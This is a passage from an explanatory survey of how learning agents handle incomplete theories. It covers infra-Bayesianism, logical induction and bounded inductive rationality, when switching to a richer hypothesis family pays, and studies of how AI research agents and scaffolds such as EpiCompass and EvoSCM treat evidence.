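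If every environment in a hypothesis assigns probability 0 to an observation, only these running totals remain, and the hypothesis no longer affects the agent's choices. When each hypothesis contains a single environment, the rule reduces to conditionalization.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the first working agent of this type. The agent had lower worst-case regret than classical learning agents in a problem with Knightian uncertainty. The tests covered only small problems in which the agent's choices don't change the state of the world.

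### Objections to infra-Bayesianism

An agent that always assumed the worst might never do anything, since it could always imagine a disaster. Supporters reply that the agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis. Other hypotheses can limit the probability of a disaster, and the agent can learn that they are true.

A more serious objection is that low regret still permits very foolish behaviour. Suppose the agent also receives a reward of 10 whenever an odd bit is a one, whatever it does. It bets that even bits repeat unless all the odd bits so far have been ones, in which case it bets against repetition. Under the repeating rule, this policy has the same worst case as always betting on repetition, because an adversary could trigger the bad bets only by giving the agent 10 on every pair, and would do more harm by making the odd bits zeros. But if the odd bits are all ones, the agent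 bets forever against a rule that has never failed, and earns 9 per pair instead of 11.

The agent can rule out this policy if it has another hypothesis that accounts for most of its good luck. Suppose that hypothesis combines the repeating rule with a rule that at least nine in every ten odd bits are ones. If the odd bits are all ones, the foolish policy earns only 90 from every ten pairs, while this hypothesis guarantees the best policy at least 100. But nobody knows how many such hypotheses an agent would need in a realistic world, or whether it could hold them all.

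Supporters answer that a natural learning algorithm would follow the best policy for some plausible hypothesis, so it would bet against the rule only if a plausible hypothesis made that worthwhile. This is reasonable, but a guarantee of low regret doesn't require an algorithm to behave this way. A stricter guarantee is hard to formulate because two partial hypotheses can both be true even if no single policy is best for both.

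Irreversible mistakes are a problem for infra-Bayesian agents as well as classical ones. In Hutter's choice between heaven and hell, no policy does well under both possibilities. Theorems about learning therefore assume the agent can recover from its mistakes. Supporters accept this limitation and treat irreversible mistakes as a separate problem, which the theory doesn't yet solve.

### A market for partial theories

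Kosoy adapted the betting argument from *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which describes a reasoner that assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. The reasoner works like a stock market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability for the statement.

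The traders in this market are computer programs that buy and sell shares. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient (polynomial-time) trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states the central theorem that a computable reasoner can meet this condition whatever process supplies its proofs.

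Suppose the market gave each distant digit of π a 20 percent probability of being a 7. If about a tenth of the digits are sevens, a trader could profit by repeatedly selling shares that pay out when a digit is a 7. Unless some efficient method predicts the digits better, the market can avoid unlimited losses only by moving its prices towards 10 percent. A trader that specializes in one pattern can therefore improve the market's forecasts without having a strategy for other statements.

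In Kosoy's version of the construction, the traders that represent partial theories are on an infinite list, and the market admits them one at a time. Each trader has a budget, and the market scales down any bet that could lose more than the trader has left. A trader stops betting permanently once its possible losses reach its budget.

Nobody knows in advance how much a good strategy might lose before it starts to win, so the market runs one copy of each trader for every whole-number budget. It divides the bets of a copy with budget b by b³, and also divides all the bets of the kth trader on the list by k². All the copies together can then lose at most about $2.70. Once a strategy has lost $10, the copies with budgets of $10 or less have stopped trading, and the remaining copies together have less than half a percent of the strategy's original influence.

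A trader that bets on the rule that bits repeat would never lose if the rule were true, so it would keep its influence until the prices reflected the rule. A trader's position on the list affects how long this takes, much as a prior would. The market calculates each new trader's budget as though that trader had been betting from the beginning, so one that would already have lost everything on past observations never places a bet.

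The market models the introduction and removal of theories without a prior over complete worlds. It also lets an agent be unsure about logical facts. An agent would need that uncertainty to learn, as physicists did in 1915, that general relativity entails the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. But the market's designer specifies the traders in advance, so the market doesn't invent new ones. Traders join in a fixed order, whatever the evidence.

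Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses computing power inefficiently, and its guarantees may take an extremely long time to have any effect. It also has no method for deciding what to think about or how to act.

### Promises and tests

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies similar ideas to decisions. Its agent faces a series of choices and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each one. A hypothesis consists of a recommended option and a promised reward for each choice. It need not describe how the world works or what the other options would have earned. The partial hypotheses in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* also concentrate on recommended actions, but they are sets of probability distributions.

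The agent produces its own estimate of the reward in each round and must meet two requirements. In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average. It must also have a good reason for repeatedly rejecting any hypothesis that promises more than its own estimate. The agent tests a hypothesis by taking the recommended option, and keeps a record:

record = sum over tests of (reward received − reward promised)

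The agent may reject the hypothesis infinitely often only if this record falls without limit, which requires infinitely many tests.

Suppose that in each round the agent can take a sure reward of 0.6 or bet on the next bit, which pays 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. One hypothesis recommends betting that each even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, and promises 1 on even rounds and nothing on odd ones. The promised reward always arrives, so the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely many times. Another hypothesis recommends the sure reward in every round and promises 0.6. The agent's estimates must eventually be at least 1 on even rounds and 0.6 on odd ones, which averages to at least 0.8. Because the agent can't overestimate on average, its actual rewards must also average at least 0.8.

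A third hypothesis recommends betting on ones in the odd rounds and promises a reward of 0.9. If half the odd bits are ones and the agent can't predict them, each test lowers its record by 0.4 on average. The agent can then reject the hypothesis but must keep testing it occasionally.

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. In each round, every hypothesis bids its promised reward or its current wealth, whichever is lower. The agent follows the highest bidder, subtracts the bid from that hypothesis's wealth and adds the reward received. Hypotheses that repeatedly promise more reward than the agent receives lose wealth until they can't bid enough to win. The agent also gives every hypothesis a small allowance in each round, so even one with a terrible record can eventually bid again.

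The allowances determine how long a new hypothesis waits before it is tested. In one of their examples, the ith hypothesis on the list receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. If another hypothesis always bids 0.6, the tenth hypothesis must accumulate more than 0.6 to win its first test, which takes about 10^26 rounds. With an allowance of 1/(√n × i²), the wait would be only about 950 rounds, but the agent would spend more rounds testing bad hypotheses. The theorem holds for both schedules because it concerns only the long run.

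Oesterheld and colleagues' agent can also cope with an environment that depends on its own reasoning. Suppose it can choose a certain reward of 0.5, or an option that gives 1 if its program would choose the certain reward and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew all the logical consequences of its own program could not consistently choose the better option, because its choice would make the other one better. Their agent learns to choose the certain reward almost always, because a hypothesis that recommends it and predicts a reward of 0.5 is always correct.

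The criterion depends only on the reward in the current round, so it does not protect against a test that does lasting damage. The agent also needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests.

### Different meanings of refutation

These approaches disagree about what counts against a partial theory and whether the theory can recover:

| Approach | What counts against a theory | Can it recover? | What is fixed in advance |
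|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy's forecaster | Bets based on it lose money | Only through copies with larger budgets | A list of incomplete models and their gamblers |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Every environment in its set makes the data impossible or improbable | Not after strict refutation | Hypotheses, their priors and the reward function |
| Logical induction | A trader loses its budget | Only through copies with larger budgets | A formal language and an ordered list of traders |
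| Bounded inductive agents | Tests earn less than it promised | Yes, through allowances | An ordered list of hypotheses and a schedule of allowances |

A hypothesis can lose influence without being false. A trader may use a true rule but bet on it badly and lose its budget. A bounded inductive agent may never test an accurate hypothesis that recommends a poor option, because the promised reward is too low. The agent may also keep following a false theory whose recommendations yield the promised reward. Similarly, Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent can succeed with a false theory that no observation contradicts.

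All four approaches still need the useful rule, or a strategy that exploits it, to be on a list that someone specified beforehand. Logical induction and bounded inductive agents add candidates gradually, but the order doesn't depend on where existing theories are failing. Even if every forecast about the odd bits keeps going wrong, the next trader added is just as likely to specialize in something else.

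## When is it worth looking for a new theory, and do AI systems do it well?

The learners in the previous sections take up new theories on a fixed schedule, or whenever somebody proposes one, without weighing the effort of a search against the benefit of a better theory. An agent that tries to weigh them can fail in three ways. It can miss the evidence that its theories are wrong, misjudge the value of looking for a better one, or look and find nothing better. Experiments published in 2026 help distinguish these failures in AI systems.

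### The price of a richer family

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, study a learner that predicts results one after another with a simple family of hypotheses. At any point it can pay to switch to a richer family, which contains the simple one, and it then uses the richer family for good. Whether this pays depends on five quantities:

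- p is the probability, given the data so far, that the learner needs the richer family.
- H is the number of predictions still to come.
- Δ is the average loss per prediction from keeping the simple family when the learner needs the richer one.
- δ is the average loss per prediction from using the richer family when the simple one would have been enough.
- c is the price of switching.

Li and colleagues use the same logarithmic loss as the bounds on Solomonoff's agent, but in nats, units of about 1.44 bits. The price is in nats too. Compared with never switching, switching now is worth

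H × (p × Δ − (1 − p) × δ) − c

The learner should switch if this is positive, which happens when

p > (c / H + δ) / (Δ + δ)

Suppose a learner is 70 percent sure that it needs the richer family. The price is 4, Δ is 0.3 and δ is 0.02. Each remaining prediction then brings an expected gain of 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.204:

| Predictions left | Expected gain before the price | Probability needed to justify switching |
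|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | not even certainty is enough |
| 15 | 3.1 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 6.1 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 20.4 | 0.19 |

The learner should keep the simple family if it has 15 predictions left, although it estimates that this family is probably inadequate. If it has 100 left, it should switch, even if it estimates that the simple family is probably adequate.

The tests described earlier don't take any of this into account. The betting test, for example, has the same threshold whether the learner has ten predictions left or ten thousand. That is the right way to decide whether the class is false, but it doesn't determine whether a replacement is worth looking for.

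### One history, several right choices

The formula compares switching now with never switching, but a learner may have other options. Li and colleagues built an environment with 16 numbered positions, each labelled 0 or 1. In the simple family, the labels are 0 up to some position and 1 from there on. In the richer family, the labels are 1 only inside an interval, so they return to 0 at the top. Each label the learner sees has an 8 percent chance of being wrong.

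An unexpected label can therefore be an error, a lasting exception at one position, or a sign that the boundary has moved or that there is an interval. Instead of switching, the learner can wait, or it can correct its predictions at a single position by memorizing the labels there, which takes fewer resources than switching.

In one history, every observation fits a boundary at position 4 except two labels at position 15. The learner has never seen position 16. The exact posterior assigns probability 0.71 to an interval and 0.21 to an exception. Suppose switching carries a penalty of 4 and 30 predictions remain. If the learner knows that position 16 comes next, it should wait, because an interval that ends at 14 and an exception at 15 predict different labels there. If it knows that position 2 comes next, it should switch at once, because all the explanations predict the same label there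 and seeing it would not help the learner choose between them.

If position 16 comes next but the penalty for adopting the richer family is 16, or only five predictions remain, the learner should patch position 15 instead. The interval is still the most probable explanation, but a patch already handles position 15, so the richer family would mainly help at position 16, which isn't enough to justify the penalty.

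More generally, a rule is better than patches only at the positions that it covers and the patches don't. If there are n such positions, and each costs the patched learner an average of g per prediction, switching is the better choice when

n × g × H > price of switching − price of a patch

The number of anomalies matters mainly as evidence of how far the rule extends. Li and colleagues placed an anomaly at each end of a stretch of positions that the learner had otherwise never seen. Switching theories was worth up to 0.14 more per remaining prediction than patching when the stretch was two positions long, and up to 0.68 more when it was five, although the number of anomalies was the same.

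### Language models that register a failure and don't act on it

Li and colleagues trained small Transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to choose actions in this environment. Some of the networks learned only from the payoffs, without being shown correct actions. The networks lost between 0.04 and 0.09 nats per episode compared with a near-optimal policy. A betting test with one fixed threshold lost 1.19, and tuning the threshold separately for every combination of prices and episode length reduced the loss to 0.42. A learner can pick up the rule without computing exact posteriors, though the networks trained on payoffs alone were worse at choosing when to patch.

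Pretrained language models did much worse. Li and colleagues tested thirteen versions of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, openly released models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models saw the observations, the prices and the number of rounds left before choosing an action. Their choices hardly varied. In OLMo 3 Instruct, for instance, the probability of switching differed by at most 0.01 between episodes with an interval and episodes with only noise.

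Yet the anomalies had affected the same models' predictions. When Li and colleagues asked for the next label instead of an action, the predictions had moved towards the interval rule in 53 to 65 percent of the situations where switching was best. Ten of the thirteen models never chose to switch in those situations. A learner considering the interval rule changes its predictions only at the positions where the rule makes a difference. The language models also changed theirs at other positions, much like a learner that tries to explain the anomalies by moving the boundary.

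Li and colleagues then told the models how much switching would gain per round, so the models only had to compare the gain with the price. Eleven of the thirteen became more likely to switch as the stated gain rose, but the price and the number of rounds left had almost no effect on their choices. Three models that could reason at length before answering, including Qwen 3 8B, gave the gain, the price and the number of rounds roughly the right weight. When the gain was not stated, Qwen 3 8B was the only one of these three to finish reasoning within the limit, and it failed to work out the gain from the observations. So reasoning helped with comparing a gain and a price, but not with estimating the gain.

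A model with 32 billion parameters also could not tell from the history alone which kind of episode it was in. These are small models by current standards, and the result may not hold for the strongest ones. The task is also easier than the one a scientist faces, because somebody has already written down the richer family, and the learner knows the price and how many predictions remain.

### Valuing a theory that nobody can describe

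Both p and Δ refer to a particular family of hypotheses, so an agent that suspects its theories are incomplete but has no idea what is missing can't calculate either. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø model such an agent in *Unintended Consequences* (2026). It has beliefs about which variables cause which, acts on those beliefs, and learns only from the results of its own actions.

In the first version of the model, the agent never doubts that one of the causal models it is considering is true, so it discovers its mistakes only if its actions happen to expose them. For example, a colonial governor in India pays a bounty for dead cobras because he expects this to reduce their number. People start to breed cobras for the money, and the cobra population grows. His theory can't explain this, so he has to abandon it. By contrast, an imaginary tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day because they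 believe the sun would not rise without it. The sun rises every day, as their theory predicts, so they never find out that the theory is false.

An agent can also be wrong forever without settling on one theory. Suppose it repeatedly chooses between two levers and considers only two theories. In one, the left lever pays out 75 percent of the time and the right one 50 percent. In the other, the figures are reversed. In fact, both levers pay out half the time. If the agent keeps pulling the left lever, it sees a rate of 50 percent and concludes that the right one is better. It switches, and the same thing happens with the right lever. Any single result is possible under both theories, so no result ever forces the agent to discard them both.

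The second version adds an agent that is aware of its own unawareness. For each action, it has a probability ξ that the result will be something its current models can't explain. It also has a guess, v*, at what such a discovery would be worth. The value of an action is then

ξ × v* + (1 − ξ) × ordinary value

where the ordinary value is the expected payoff under the agent's current models, including later payoffs.

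Suppose a sunrise is worth 10 to the tribe, performing the ritual reduces that day's payoff by 1, and each day's payoff counts for 90 percent as much as the previous day's. Performing the ritual forever is then worth 9 / 0.1 = 90. According to their theory, if they skipped it once, they would lose one day's payoff and be left with 0.9 × 90 = 81. Let v* be 100, and suppose one morning without a sunrise would end their doubts. They should then try skipping the ritual only if 100 × ξ + 81 × (1 − ξ) is more than 90, which requires ξ to be above 0.47. If the ritual reduces the payoff by 9 instead of 1, performing it forever is worth only 10, and any ξ above about 0.011 is enough.

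Suspicion therefore changes what the agent does mainly when its known options are poor. This is plausible as a description of people, and it suggests why a comfortable false theory can last so long. It is incomplete as advice, because the agent has to supply ξ and v* itself. Halpern and colleagues allow ξ to change with experience but don't specify how, and an agent that can't describe the missing theory has little basis for estimating its value. The catch-all hypothesis raised much the same problem.

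### The experiment that no current theory recommends

To notice that its theory is false, an agent has to run an experiment that could refute it, and it may have to search for one. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* that a sensible-looking agent may never run such an experiment.

Their example has two experiments. According to the agent's theory, measurements in the first scatter around an unknown value θ, and measurements in the second scatter around 0 whatever θ is. The theory is right about the first experiment. In the second, the measurements really scatter around some other number, say 5. The agent always picks the experiment that it expects to tell it most about θ. If v is its remaining uncertainty about θ, measured as a variance, and σ² is the variance of the measurement noise, the expected information from one more run of the first experiment is

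½ × ln(1 + v / σ²)

Suppose v equals σ² at the start. The first measurement then has an expected yield of 0.35 nats. After a hundred measurements the yield is 0.005, but it never reaches zero. The second experiment gives no information about θ, so its expected yield is exactly zero. The agent therefore repeats the first experiment forever. It grows more certain about θ but never runs the second experiment, the only one that would show its theory is wrong.

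Considering several theories doesn't remove this blind spot if they all leave out the same mechanism. An agent that looks for experiments where its theories predict different results will pass over an experiment where they all predict the same wrong result.

### Choosing a revision together with its test

Ma and colleagues' remedy is to propose a change to the theory and an experiment together. Their system might suggest, for instance, that a response levels off at high doses instead of rising in a straight line. It then looks for experiments that, if the suggestion is right, would produce results no version of the current theory could explain.

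The same version of the theory has to account for all the experiments. Suppose a theory implies that two experiments have the same average result, without specifying what it is, and the true averages differ. Each experiment alone fits the theory, because the agent can adjust the average to match, but the two together refute it. When Ma and colleagues let the system adjust the theory separately for each experiment, it found the right mechanism in 70.5 percent of cases, down from 89.5 percent.

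The system revises its theory only after the new observations have refuted the whole current class in a betting test like the one described earlier, even if a proposed revision scores well. In one case, a straight line and a curve that levels off were almost indistinguishable in the initial data. The system chose an experiment 2.6 times as far out as the edge of those data, and the straight line failed there.

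Ma and colleagues tested the system on 400 simulated environments in which the initial theory lacked some mechanism, allowing 32 experiments in each:

| Method | Correct mechanism found | Candidate theories fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Revision and experiment chosen together | 89.5% | 46 |
| Same test, revision and experiment chosen separately | 79.5% | 68 |
| Large library of theories from the start | 77.0% | 422 |
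| Experiments on which the candidates disagree | 57.75% | 41 |
| Experiments spread evenly | 47.0% | 38 |

The comparison with the large library is some evidence against holding every theory from the start. Even in a small simulated world, the library needed about nine times as many fits as the system and found fewer of the right answers. But the system had an advantage because it had been trained on 2,000 environments with the same six kinds of missing mechanism.

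The system can make only the revisions that a fixed grammar allows, which include interactions between variables, responses that level off, outside forces, delays and one hidden variable, in combinations of up to three. Ma and colleagues also tested it in 200 environments whose true mechanism the grammar could not express, such as an abrupt switch from one state to another. The system correctly reported that its grammar was insufficient in 88 percent of them and endorsed a false theory in 5.5 percent. It is thus quite good at recognizing when its grammar lacks the right mechanism, but someone else has to add that mechanism.

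### Do AI research agents change their minds?

Companies and laboratories increasingly use language models, which don't have an explicit grammar of revisions, as research agents that propose hypotheses and run experiments. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) examined how such agents treat evidence. They ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific domains. Some tasks mostly required carrying out a known procedure, such as a molecular simulation. Others, such as working out which metal ions are in a solution, required forming and testing hypotheses.

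For a balanced sample of these runs, they analysed the trace, the written record of the agent's reasoning and actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in each trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments, and marked how they were connected. The researchers then counted patterns:

| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent obtained a result and carried on without using it | 68% |
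| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| The agent stated a hypothesis and didn't test it | 53% |
| The agent revised a belief because evidence refuted it | 26% |
| Several independent tests bore on one hypothesis | 7% |

Each figure is the share of traces in which a pattern occurred at least once, so agents didn't necessarily ignore 68 percent of their evidence or respond to only 26 percent of refutations. An agent whose first hypothesis was right also had nothing to revise. Ignoring a result is less serious in a routine procedure than in a test of a hypothesis. The rate of ignoring evidence was 82 percent in the procedural tasks and lower, but still high, at 60 percent in the tasks that depended on hypotheses.

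One of the three models under study also labelled the traces. On 25 traces that people checked, its labels matched theirs 95.7 percent of the time, slightly more often than their labels matched one another's.

Ríos-García and colleagues also gave agents part of the record of an earlier successful run. One or two steps were enough to help with procedural tasks, but on tasks that depended on hypotheses, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. The researchers conclude that the fault lies in the models and that better scaffolding, the software that prompts a model and runs its tools, can't fix it. The choice of scaffold accounted for only 1.5 percent of the variation in success that their statistical analysis could explain, compared with 41.4 percent for the models' reasoning ability. But the researchers compared only two simple scaffolds, and neither kept track of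 hypotheses.

### Keeping a record of hypotheses

*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces EpiCompass, a scaffold that stores an agent's hypotheses in a tree. Each entry lists the observations that support or contradict the hypothesis and the agent's current confidence in it. After every experiment, the system rechecks all the hypotheses against all the data. The agent must review the whole tree before it submits an answer.

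Yu and colleagues used newer models than Ríos-García and colleagues did. One benchmark, NewtonBench, asks agents to discover altered versions of physical laws. The scaffold EpiCompass raised the share of laws recovered from 46.6 to 60.9 percent with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and from 37.7 to 53.0 percent with Gemini-3.7-Flash. So a scaffold can make a considerable difference, at least with these models.

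Yu and colleagues also sorted the mistakes that Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite made in 243 runs:

| Mistake | Simple scaffold | EpiCompass |
|---|---|---|
| Making a claim that the agent's own data don't support | 25.1% | 19.8% |
| Recognizing a conflict but keeping the belief | 15.7% | 9.5% |
| Considering too narrow a range of hypotheses | 16.9% | 14.8% |

The record helped most with beliefs the agent already knew had problems. It did little to widen the range of hypotheses, with an improvement of about five runs. This fits the difference between noticing a refutation and generating a better theory, since a list of failures can remind an agent that its hypothesis has failed without suggesting a replacement. None of the categories measures whether the agent was right that further search was worthwhile.

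A record of past findings can also change which questions an agent rates as worth asking. AutoDiscovery, an earlier system, searches a dataset for surprising hypotheses. It asks a language model how likely a hypothesis is, tests the hypothesis on the data, asks again, and rewards the search when the estimate changes a lot. But it always starts from the model's original estimate, ignoring what the search has already found. A hypothesis that follows from an earlier finding can therefore still count as surprising.

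*Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026) shows the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its opinion. In runs of 200 hypotheses, this reduced the number of surprises from about 85 to 53, so more than a third of the apparent discoveries could have been expected from earlier findings. Human experts reviewed surprising hypotheses from neuroscience and social science and thought that earlier findings already pointed to 25 to 30 percent of them.

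Rewarding the search only for surprises that survived this correction had no consistent effect on how many it found. Agarwal and colleagues got better results by changing how the system chose its next hypothesis. They made it skip hypotheses to which earlier findings were already strongly relevant, discard near-duplicates and prefer unfamiliar topics. It then found about 31 percent more lasting surprises, or roughly 41 more in 500 experiments. This measures novelty relative to one language model's beliefs, not importance. The system may also skip hypotheses that have conflicting evidence and so deserve a second look.

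### Generating a better theory

*EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns each hypothesis into a causal model that a computer can run. The system keeps about six rival models. It chooses an experiment for which they predict different results, records each prediction, and compares it with the actual result. A language model then describes in words what went wrong and revises the causal models. It can add or remove a causal link, add or remove a hidden variable, change the form of an equation, or adjust its numbers. The system keeps a revised model only if it also fits the earlier experiments.

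EvoSCM can add a hidden cause, unlike the learner in *Formalizing Neurath's Ship*. Its four kinds of revision are fixed in advance, like the grammar in Ma and colleagues' system, but its language model can write almost any equation within them.

Zhao and colleagues report large gains with EvoSCM. On DiscoverPhysics, a set of simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of motion, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 7 percent of single attempts with the ordinary scaffold and 56 percent with EvoSCM. In a task about working out which genes regulate which, GPT-5.6-Luna recovered the entire network 19 percent of the time without EvoSCM and 77 percent with it.

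To find out which parts mattered, Zhao and colleagues removed them one at a time and scored the explanations of the physical worlds:

| Version | Explanation score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 75% |
| Free rewriting instead of the four kinds of revision | 71% |
| One causal model instead of six | 63% |
| Hypotheses in ordinary prose instead of causal models | 48% |
| Experiments chosen at random | 47% |

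Prescribing the kinds of revision made little difference. Most of the gain came from stating hypotheses precisely enough to make predictions and choosing experiments that could distinguish between those hypotheses. The choice of experiments still depends on disagreement among the current models, so the blind spot that Ma and colleagues describe can still occur when all six models omit the same thing.

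In one simulated world, the system started with a force that weakened in proportion to distance. That model overestimated the force at medium range, so after 30 rounds the system added a factor that makes the force fade faster. The model was still wrong at very short range, and by round 59 the system had changed how distance enters the equation so that the force levels off near the centre. The system made each revision in response to a particular error, which a search that merely adds the next theory on a list would not do.

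However, both additions match ideas that physicists published decades ago, the first by Hideki Yukawa in 1935 and the second by Robert Jastrow in 1951. Both may well have been in the language model's training data. The experiment shows that a system can find the right known idea when its theory fails, which is valuable because most scientific problems don't need a new concept. It doesn't show whether the system could have produced Yukawa's idea before Yukawa did. Testing that would require a problem whose solution isn't in the training data, and in a simulated world somebody has to write down the hidden law first.
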